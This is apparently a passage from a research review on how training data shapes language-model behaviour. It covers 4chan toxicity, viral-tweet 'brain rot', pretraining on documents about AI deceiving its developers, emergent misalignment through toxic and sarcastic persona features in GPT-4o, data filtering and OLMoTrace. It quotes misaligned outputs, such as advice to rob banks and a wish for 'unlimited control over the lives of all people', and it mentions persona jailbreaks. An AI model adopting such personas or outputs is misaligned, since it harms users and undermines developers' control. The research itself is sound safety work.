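More 4chan data reduced the treated models' toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the Toxigen score went from 38.86 with no 4chan to 33.91 at 5%, 27.45 at 10%, 26.88 at 15% and 29.34 at 20%. With supervised fine-tuning, toxicity was also lowest at 15%.

Li and colleagues don't establish the reason, but two opposing effects could plausibly explain it. Adding more 4chan data makes hostile continuations more likely, so the treatment has more to undo. It also makes the model's concept of toxicity more distinct, but with diminishing returns. In the tiny models, entanglement stopped falling much once the rare features were about as common as the others. Beyond that point, more 4chan data would mostly just add hostility.

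The 10% share is not a general recommendation. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share by experiment, and a large developer may already have enough toxic text. In this experiment, 10% of the data was a little over two billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of a three-trillion-token collection such as Dolma. It is unclear whether the share or the number of examples matters, as it is for memorised strings.

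### Viral tweets after instruction tuning

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four assistant models that had already been instruction-tuned, trained them further on tweets from 2021 to 2023, and then gave them another short round of instruction tuning with 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by quality, treating clickbait, conspiracy theories and empty boasting as junk. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and training went through it three times.

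The popular tweets did more damage. The table compares models trained only on control tweets with models trained only on short, popular ones. In the reasoning test, the model should work through school science questions step by step. In the long-context test, it has to find and combine details in a long text. The last column gives the percentage of personality questionnaire answers that indicate psychopathy.

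| Model | Reasoning, control → junk | Long context, control → junk | "Psychopathy", control → junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 0.8 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 4.4 → 12.2 |

All four models got worse, but the large losses in the paper's summary are Llama's and aren't typical of the group. Qwen3 4B's score on the long-context test hardly changed. Xing and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the junk tweets, and its score on the harder science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7. That comparison is with the original model, so some of the drop could come from training on tweets of any kind.

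The second definition had weaker effects. Training on low-quality tweets reduced Llama's reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7, but training on a mixture with 20% good tweets did not reduce it (77.6).

Much of the reasoning loss came from models answering without first writing out their reasoning. After training on popular tweets, Llama skipped this step in 84% of its wrong answers. Short tweets would teach that habit, but length doesn't fully explain the loss. Selecting tweets by length alone left Llama's reasoning score 10.0 points below the control, while selecting by popularity alone left it 16.6 points below. Llama corrected many of its answers when GPT-4o-mini pointed out the missing steps and other mistakes, so it hadn't entirely lost the ability to reason.

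### Personality scores and repair

Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before any tweets to 75.7, but the meaning of that increase is uncertain. Long tweets that nobody had liked raised the score to 39.7, so a large part of the change came from further training on Twitter text in general. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk. It was 39.3 with 20% junk, 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%. Narcissism rose from 21.9 in the control to 47.0, and agreeableness fell from 75.3 to 64.3. The questionnaire is multiple-choice, so these scores reflect which answers a model selects, not how it would talk to a customer.

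The junk tweets weren't especially hostile. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity was 0.052, compared with 0.031 for the control tweets. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how insults affect a model.

Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama with up to 50,000 instruction examples, or with up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text followed by instruction tuning. Instruction tuning helped more. Even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long context, and their score for going along with harmful requests was 17.4 points worse. Judging by the main experiment, repair recovered roughly 3 of the 20 points lost on reasoning and 14 of the 23 lost on long context.

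This shows that a modest repair failed, not that the damage is permanent, because Alpaca is small compared with the data developers use to build an assistant. The harm also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At a tenth of the original rate, the long-context score was 87.6 after training on junk tweets and 91.9 after training on control tweets. At ten times the original rate, it fell to 11.6 with junk tweets and to 40.3 even with control tweets.

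### The same documents early and late

The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether timing matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a better test because the researchers added the same kind of text at different stages.

Under the persona account of Marks and colleagues, a model could learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from stories and articles about AI assistants. To study such writing, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with better data. They also trained some models on synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, for instance by deceiving their developers, and others on documents in which AI systems faced the same choices and behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the data.

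The test described a situation and offered the model one good and one bad action. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before and after the same instruction tuning, which used 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs.

| When the documents were added | Bad-AI documents, base | Bad-AI documents, tuned | Good-AI documents, base | Good-AI documents, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
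| Never | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| After midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Training on documents about bad AI made every base model worse. After tuning, however, the model that had trained on them throughout made fewer bad choices than the model that had never trained on them. Models that trained on them late in training made more, even though they had trained on only about a tenth as many documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on them throughout may have helped for the same reason as early exposure to 4chan posts, which made bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

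The researchers also report a result that this explanation doesn't predict. The model trained on bad-AI documents throughout improved sharply at the start of midtraining, before any instruction tuning, while it was still training on more of those documents. The researchers have no clear explanation for this, and they trained each model only once. The ordinary base model made the bad choice 44.7% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

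Good examples had a larger and more dependable effect than bad ones. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) offers further evidence that the last stretch of pretraining matters. It compared safety-related text with ordinary web text in that stretch, then applied the same tuning. On one set of harmful requests, a score for how far the model's refusals had eroded was 35.7 with the safety text and 51.2 without it.

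News coverage of incidents like pizza glue and "MechaHitler" is also text about how assistants behave. Most of it describes the behaviour as a failure, which might help, but Tice and colleagues didn't test that kind of coverage.

### What filters achieve

Developers usually try to remove offensive material before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual and other harmful content and then giving the model separate safety training.

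Filtering can work very well for specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology using a keyword list and, in one version, a classifier that rechecked some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on the harder version of a test of that knowledge, and about as well as unfiltered models on general subjects. Extensive further training on biology papers restored much less of the knowledge in these models than in models that had learned to suppress it.

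Pretraining a model on only the safest text may not make it refuse more harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of web text, tuned them for safety, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems. After that last step, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text that explained what was wrong with it lowered the rate to 33.6%. Also adding examples of refusals and lessons about ethics lowered it to 20.0%.

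O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a distinction between precise facts and tendencies could reconcile these findings. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never trains on those documents can't state the facts. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. The model may also need examples of rudeness to learn what to avoid. This distinction fits the three forms of persistence well. Removing the Rickroll's code from the data should remove it from the answers, because a bait link is a precise fact, but deleting a few forums probably wouldn't get rid of a tendency such as sarcasm.

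Filtering the training data also doesn't control what text a model is given later. The filtered biology models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. For the same reason, filtering wouldn't have stopped the pizza glue advice.

Developers can also keep the text but rewrite or label it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite pairs of /pol/ posts from 100,000 threads, with the aim of removing the abuse and keeping any useful facts. Li and colleagues tested two methods that leave the text unchanged but label it as toxic or harmless. With the harmless label in the prompt, toxicity on Toxigen fell to 22.02 with one method and 18.99 with the other, about half the clean model's score. The labels made hardly any difference on Real Toxicity Prompts.

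### From insults to pranks

Both main results can be true. The 4chan posts were in the pretraining data from the start, and all the treatment came afterwards. The tweets were added to finished assistants, and only a light repair followed. The documents about bad AI had opposite effects at those two stages, so timing plausibly explains part of the difference.

The experiments also measured different things, and a model can become more polite while getting worse at science questions. Li and colleagues might not have noticed a loss of reasoning because their models could do little of it to begin with, scoring 31% on MMLU, only six points above guessing. Larger models have more internal dimensions, so a rare concept may not need to share its direction with others, and the advantage of extra 4chan posts could shrink.

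None of these studies counted pranks, and toxicity is a poor substitute. A program that looks for offensive language would probably give a low score to advice to delete System32 or a friendly suggestion to put glue on a pizza, because neither contains an insult. A racist rant scores high but isn't a prank. The 4chan result is most relevant to an assistant's hostile tone and less relevant to its sarcasm, which can be polite. OpenAI's researchers have looked directly for sarcastic and toxic characters inside GPT-4o.

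Researchers could adapt the 4chan experiment to pranks fairly easily. They would add threads of fake technical advice to the training data, some with replies that expose the joke and some without. One group of models would train on these threads throughout pretraining and another only at the end, and all would get the same instruction tuning. Researchers would then ask the models ordinary questions about slow laptops and flat phone batteries, and count how often each model repeated a prank and how often it warned against one.

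## Sarcastic and toxic characters inside GPT-4o

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a sarcastic forum thread, and instruction tuning then teaches it to answer politely. If the sarcastic voice is still in the weights, later training could bring it back. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work. The fine-tuned version began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

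Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as bad advice about cars, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues first discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues later looked inside GPT-4o for the cause and found features for a toxic character and several sarcastic ones.

### Bad advice on eight subjects

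GPT-4o itself wrote the training data, which covered eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each subject had 6,000 questions, and each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers resemble prank advice and were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set and then asked it 44 questions about other topics. A second model graded the answers, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

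This score leaves out harmless jokes, so it is a poor measure of how often a model joked. If an answer was clearly satirical or absurd but not harmful, the grader treated it as incoherent, and the researchers generated a replacement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these absurd answers.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. For each token, it approximates the activity x, a long list of numbers, as a sum:

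x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, only 64 of which could be active on any one token. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for something specific. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. Any feature it found was therefore already in the model before the model became an assistant.

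They then ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad-advice training and measured how much each feature's average activity increased. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, averaged over nine misaligned models. Features are numbered by rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

A feature can become more active without causing anything, so the next step was steering. The researchers added each feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o while it answered the questions:

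new activity = old activity + strength × d

The researchers tried all 1,000 features at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of those, they tested 15 strengths and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They then selected the ten features with the strongest effects.

All ten features caused misalignment, as expected, since the procedure selects features that do. Surprisingly, six of them concern sarcasm or something closely related. Three are directly about sarcasm, and the other three concern descriptions of what not to do, ironic understatement and scathing reviews.

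### The text that activates them

The researchers worked out what each feature represents by finding the text that activates it most strongly. These are the four features with the strongest effects:

| Feature | Label | Examples of web text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Two German airmen laughing about their wartime attacks; a report on awards for sexist remarks |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | A mock yoga lesson in which the student lands on their neck; a mock guide to running a hostile workplace |
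| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | A news story about a politician's sarcastic dig at a rival party; a football coach's sarcastic interviews |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | An email exchange in which David Thorne offers free logos and pie charts to a man who hasn't paid him |

These examples come from WebText, GPT-2's training data. They illustrate what activates the features, but GPT-4o may not have trained on these particular pages.

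Feature #89 is the closest match to the advice to delete System32. It activates on long passages of terrible advice written like a helpful guide. A prank works only if readers miss the joke, but they are supposed to get it in examples like the mock yoga lesson. The examples therefore don't show whether the feature also activates on a prank that looks completely sincere.

In chat logs, all three sarcasm features activate most strongly when a user has told the assistant to be sarcastic. Feature #10 responds to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and especially to those that give the model an unruly new character. The feature's activity separated these "persona jailbreaks" from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues think the feature represents a character and not just offensive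 words.

### What steering did

Adding feature #10 to ordinary GPT-4o made its answers sound like a comic-book villain's. When offered one wish, it answered with a request for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Subtracting the same feature from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main set of experiments.

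Feature #10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate. Feature #31 increased factual errors. Feature #55 had the strongest effect on satirical and absurd answers, and it was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more of those answers. This is the study's best evidence that a model can pick up a joking manner from bad advice, though the comparison used only one training run per dataset.

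### Why bad advice brings back a character

Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the new examples, and a toxic character makes bad advice easier to predict. Wang and colleagues checked this by steering the original GPT-4o with feature #10 and measuring the −log p penalty on the training data. The penalty fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the penalty by strengthening the character, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too.

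Marks and colleagues describe the same process in terms of new evidence about who is speaking. A person who gives dangerous medical advice could be malicious or sarcastic, and is probably not a competent, well-meaning assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 99% probability that the speaker is a sincere helper and 1% that it is a sarcastic adviser. The helper gives bad advice 1% of the time and the sarcastic adviser 50% of the time. One piece of bad advice raises the probability of the sarcastic adviser to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Real fine-tuning works in much smaller steps, over thousands of examples, but the same logic explains how a rare voice could become dominant.

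It also predicts that context matters. If the user explicitly asked for a bad answer, a sincere helper would give one too, so the answer reveals little about the speaker. Marks and colleagues report that when researchers changed the training prompts to request insecure code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. By the same reasoning, ruinous tips should do less harm in a thread that asks for the worst advice possible than in one where somebody wants help.

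Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that such voices stay in the weights in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. At each snapshot, they had the model write about a character with a trait, such as rudeness, and about one with the opposite trait. They then subtracted the model's average activity in the second case from its average in the first, which gave them a direction for the trait without an autoencoder.

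Directions for traits such as "evil" already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early snapshots still brought out the traits when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to the finished assistant. Fine-tuning on example conversations weakened only the effect of the "impolite" direction. The effects of "evil" and "sycophantic" fell during preference optimisation, which used the same method that worked so well on the model pretrained on 4chan posts. Humour developed much more slowly and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

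### Errors written by people

A model wrote all the bad advice used in the main experiments. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including insecure code from real projects and wrong answers to maths questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Flawed data led to only slightly more misalignment than good data, and feature #10 was not very active.

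One answer in the appendix, from a model fine-tuned on harmless Python functions, reads like a forum joke. Asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, the model suggested a polite request, then a sign, and then peeing on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". The joke may well owe something to pretraining, but it didn't come from the fine-tuning data, so an answer like this doesn't by itself show that a model was fine-tuned on trolling.

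The researchers suspect that human writing disrupts GPT-4o because it differs from the model's own. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the datasets, often in ways that were hard to notice, models trained on the rewritten versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. None of the human datasets consisted of deliberate pranks, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out a stronger effect from clearly malicious writing.

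### Recovery after about 200 good examples

A small amount of good data reversed most of the change. The researchers further trained the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps of four examples each. The study gives the total as 120 examples in its text but 200 in its summary table. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, even though it was unrelated to code.

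However, on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps of repair. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original GPT-4o. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have made the toxic persona less active without undoing everything the model had learned.

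Even so, this was far easier than repairing the reasoning of the Llama model trained on viral tweets. Changing which character the model plays may take much less training than restoring a skill.

The toxic feature can also reveal a problem early. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on old support conversations could therefore strengthen the toxic character without seeing any change in the assistant's answers.

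### Four open models

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search on four models that anyone can download. The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and trained a comparison version on good advice about the same subject. They then asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. No version trained on good advice gave more than one misaligned answer out of 240.

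For each model, they picked about 30 of the features that had increased most, choosing those whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery or something similar. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. For steering, it includes only settings where no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | After bad-advice training | Strongest feature | Sarcasm or parody feature |
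|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1 | 24.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5 | 35.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0 | 62.1 | 11.3 |

The 62.1% comes from a feature that activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character. This feature was unusual, since only 25 of the 126 selected features caused any misalignment.

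As a check, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, taken from the same group of features that had increased most. The random features caused misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones, so the descriptions helped identify features that matter. The study reports no such baseline for Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking result, though random features would have to behave very differently there than in the other three models to explain a rate of 62%.

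Sarcasm played a smaller but consistent part. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise had the fourth- or fifth-largest increase after training on each kind of bad advice. Steering with it produced misaligned answers only about a tenth of the time, which makes sense because sarcastic answers aren't necessarily harmful. Subtracting a similar feature from Qwen reduced misalignment from 21.3% to 5.0% after the legal training and from 26.7% to 11.7% after the security training. Sarcasm therefore seems to contribute to misalignment even where it is a weak cause by itself.

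### Is it really a character?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question whether these models have taken on a persona. They found that a fine-tuned model gives its worst answers to questions that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance by comparing the original model's internal activity on each question with its average activity on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the "evilness" of the answer averaged −0.73. Models that they had told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. They argue that if fine-tuning had switched on a general evil character, the fine-tuned models should look more like the prompted ones.

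The format of the training data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice and chat datasets as code, or a code dataset as advice, without changing the content, the new versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" taken from a model trained on insecure code, but misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

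This is good evidence against a complete switch between characters. It is weaker evidence against the features that Wang and colleagues found, because a character could become stronger in some situations than in others, and different datasets did activate different features in GPT-4o. The dispute remains open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can properly test them against each other. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that research on misalignment needs stronger causal evidence.

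Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Their comparison models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, rarely misbehaved at all. The difference between ordinary and badly fine-tuned assistants is therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

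### A search of one million web documents

If these features existed before fine-tuning, they must have come from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of web page were responsible. The training data of their four models is secret, so they used a million web documents from Dolma 3, an open collection. They ran the documents through each model and, for each of 23 harmful features, ranked the documents by the feature's average activity.

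Some features activated on text about a recognisable subject. The "evil" jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 activated on descriptions of villains, including some from fan sites, and other features activated on stories about domination and abuse. The sarcasm features activated on documents that covered many subjects and shared only irony and mockery. For some features, no single topic accounted for more than 10% of the documents that activated them most. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere.

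To test whether such documents can cause misalignment, the researchers took the 50,000 highest-ranked documents for each of three features and filtered them for quality and harmful content. For each remaining document, a model wrote a question that the document might answer, and the researchers kept the best 1,000 pairs. They made two versions of each set. In one, GPT-4o mini removed web clutter but kept the human writer's text. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

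Fine-tuning on the human texts produced little misalignment. The rate never exceeded 4.6%, and in the run that reached it, 32% of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on the raw documents, without the matching questions, worked even less well and often made the models write something like a web page instead of an answer.

The synthetic pairs caused misalignment, with rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, while incoherence stayed below 10%. The Gemma 2 result came from documents found with Gemma 3's feature, so the effect wasn't specific to one model. Synthetic pairs based on random documents also caused some misalignment, but less than pairs based on the selected documents at the same learning rate: 4.0% versus 10.4% in Gemma 3, and 3.8% versus 6.3% in Gemma 2.

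That difference suggests that the documents' content matters, but it doesn't show that the features were needed to find those documents. The selected documents had also passed a filter that scored them for harmful content, and the random ones apparently hadn't. Applying the same filter to 50,000 random documents might have produced equally harmful pairs.

It is also unclear why the human texts failed. The synthetic pairs are formatted like an assistant's answers and phrased like a model's writing, and either feature could be essential. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the format matters, while OpenAI's experiments with lightly rewritten answers suggest that the phrasing does. Prank advice from forums would help separate the two, because people wrote it as answers to questions. Neither OpenAI's human datasets nor Vetter's documents included such advice.

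### Text that activates a feature and text that created it

When the highest-ranked documents activate a feature, this shows that the model recognises something in them, but not that they taught it to be villainous or sarcastic. A sarcasm feature should also activate on a sarcastic blog post published after the model's training ended, and that post can't have helped to create the feature. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they don't know whether any of the documents they found were in the models' training data.

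The ranking could be misleading even with the right data. It favours documents that are intensely sarcastic throughout, but the model may have learned sarcasm mainly from millions of mildly sarcastic comments that would not rank near the top. Gradient-based attribution methods, such as Concept Influence, are meant to estimate a document's contribution more directly.

The researchers' own check has a similar limit. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 top documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. This shows that the documents can reinforce an existing feature, which is much easier than creating one. The human texts didn't cause misalignment, but they may still have shaped the feature in pretraining, because fine-tuning a finished assistant on a thousand documents is a poor test of how years of web text affect a model that hasn't yet learned what sarcasm is.

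The choice of features adds more uncertainty because Vetter and colleagues picked them by hand, using descriptions written mostly by other models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give an example of a misleading description in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. One feature in a small Qwen model was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it activated on statements like "as an AI". Adding a moderate amount of it made the model write like a contemplative philosopher rather than produce more disclaimers, though many of its answers were no longer fully coherent. A feature called "Sarcastic Praise" may likewise do something other than produce sarcasm, and the documents that activate it could then be evidence about the wrong trait.

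The direct test of how a kind of document affects a model is to train one model with it and another without it. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford this, but Tice and colleagues did it for writing about AI. They used a keyword list, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The resulting base model chose the bad action in 31% of the test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained on everything. Repeating this for sarcasm would be harder, because keywords can't identify a mocking tone.

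## OLMoTrace and searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, anyone can check whether it contains a particular bait link, and on which pages. A sarcastic tone is harder to search for because it has no fixed wording. Even for a link, reading trillions of tokens from beginning to end for every search would take far too long. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that checks a whole answer in a few seconds. The tool highlights parts of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and links them to documents that contain them.

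OLMoTrace starts searching only after the model has finished answering, so the documents it finds are not part of the model's input, even though the list looks like the sources under an AI search answer.

### A sorted index of positions

OLMoTrace is fast because Ai2 sorted the training data in advance, using a structure called a suffix array. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) adapted suffix arrays to collections of trillions of tokens.

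Take the text "click this link then click this video". Each of its seven words begins a string that runs to the end of the text. A suffix array lists the seven starting positions in the alphabetical order of those strings:

| Row | Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | click this link then click this video |
| 2 | 5 | click this video |
| 3 | 3 | link then click this video |
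| 4 | 4 | then click this video |
| 5 | 2 | this link then click this video |
| 6 | 6 | this video |
| 7 | 7 | video |

All copies of a phrase are now in one block. To count "click this", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. In this example there are two copies, at positions 1 and 5. The program finds each row by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain that row, and repeating. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion rows. The real index uses tokens instead of words but works the same way.

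The same search also finds partial matches. Suppose a model's answer contains "this link works". That phrase isn't in the text, but it would belong between rows 5 and 6, so one of those two rows must contain the longest match. Row 5 shares the words "this link". OLMoTrace runs this search from every token in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a position. That comes to about 32 terabytes for the 4.6 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 32B's training data. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

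### Choosing passages and ranking documents

Many matches are ordinary phrases that nobody would want to trace, so OLMoTrace keeps only the more unusual ones. It scores each matching passage by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Here p(t) is token t's share of all the training data. A low score usually means the passage is long and contains uncommon tokens. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring passages, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it keeps 23 for a 458-token answer. An earlier version kept the longest passages instead, and the documents it found were less relevant.

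A video code should score well on this measure because it probably consists of several uncommon tokens. However, OLMoTrace may highlight only the last part of a YouTube link, because a passage can't continue past a full stop and the address contains at least one.

For each passage, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, picking at random if there are more. It then ranks all the documents with BM25, a keyword-search score that researchers also use as a baseline for influence functions. The query is the user's prompt plus the whole answer, so documents that share distinctive words with the conversation rank higher.

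In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues had a person score the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's scores for the same documents were slightly lower but correlated with the person's at 0.73, so the researchers used GPT-4o to improve the settings. In the final version, GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3 to 63.3% of the first documents and 55.1% of the top five.

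These scores measure whether a document is on topic, not whether it influenced the model. If OLMo answered a request for an email tutorial with the Rickroll link, BM25 would rank pages about email that happened to contain the link above pages about Rick Astley, even if the model had learned the link mainly from the Astley pages.

### Models with searchable data

OLMoTrace covered three instruction-tuned models at its launch in April 2025, including OLMo 2 32B. Ai2 connected it to the Olmo 3 models that November. In December, Ai2 updated its announcement of that family, *Olmo 3*, to introduce two Olmo 3.1 models in the Playground, the chat website that hosts OLMoTrace. Ai2 was still linking to the Playground on 30 November 2026.

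infini-gram's public search service covers fewer models. Its *API Endpoint* documentation page lists indexes for the full training data of the three original models but none for Olmo 3. OLMo 2 is therefore the easier choice for anyone who wants to count how often a string appears in the training data.

### Tracing a Rickroll in OLMo 2

Suppose OLMo 2 32B sends a user the Rickroll link instead of a tutorial. A tester would first repeat the request with search off and a neutral system prompt, as in the test for separating weights, retrieval and prompts. The tester should record how often the link appears and copy the link's code exactly.

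The tester would then count the code in the training data. Nobody seems to have published that count for any model. The blogger's count, in nor-blog (2024), covers GitHub, which isn't itself a training set.

A count takes seconds, but it is easy to get wrong. infini-gram splits a query into tokens and finds only matches with the same token boundaries. The code may be split one way after a space and another way after the "=" in a YouTube address, so a search for the bare code could miss most of the links. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, that related service searches by character and is case-sensitive, as YouTube is. It covers DCLM-baseline, the web collection that supplies about 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens. The rest includes computer code, where placeholder links are likely, so the tester would still need infini-gram for that part.

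The 0.1% in the Rickroll example was invented, but two counts would give a real figure to compare with it. Dividing the count for "watch?v=dQw4w9WgXcQ" by the count for "watch?v=" gives the Rickroll's share of standard YouTube addresses. Dividing it instead by the count for "watch?v=d", then "watch?v=dQ" and so on, gives its share of the addresses that match up to each character. infini-gram can also count how often the code appears within 100 tokens of a word such as "tutorial", although it estimates the count from a sample when either string is very common.

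The tuning data has only 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 4,575 billion for pretraining, but it needs a separate count because the model trains on it last, and late copies had a stronger effect in *Hubble*. A Rickroll in an example conversation could also be part of an answer that the model learns to imitate. In a preference pair, the effect would depend on whether the link was in the preferred answer or the rejected one. Liu told VentureBeat that OLMoTrace had already revealed that some of OLMo 2's tuning examples were "not good".

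infini-gram has one index for OLMo 2's pretraining data and another for all its training data. Subtracting the first count from the second gives the copies in midtraining and tuning combined. To separate those, the tester can download the tuning data, which has just 1.7 million documents, and search it directly. The total may still understate how often the model trained on the link. Ai2 left midtraining sources out of the index if they were already in the pretraining data, even though the model trained on them again.

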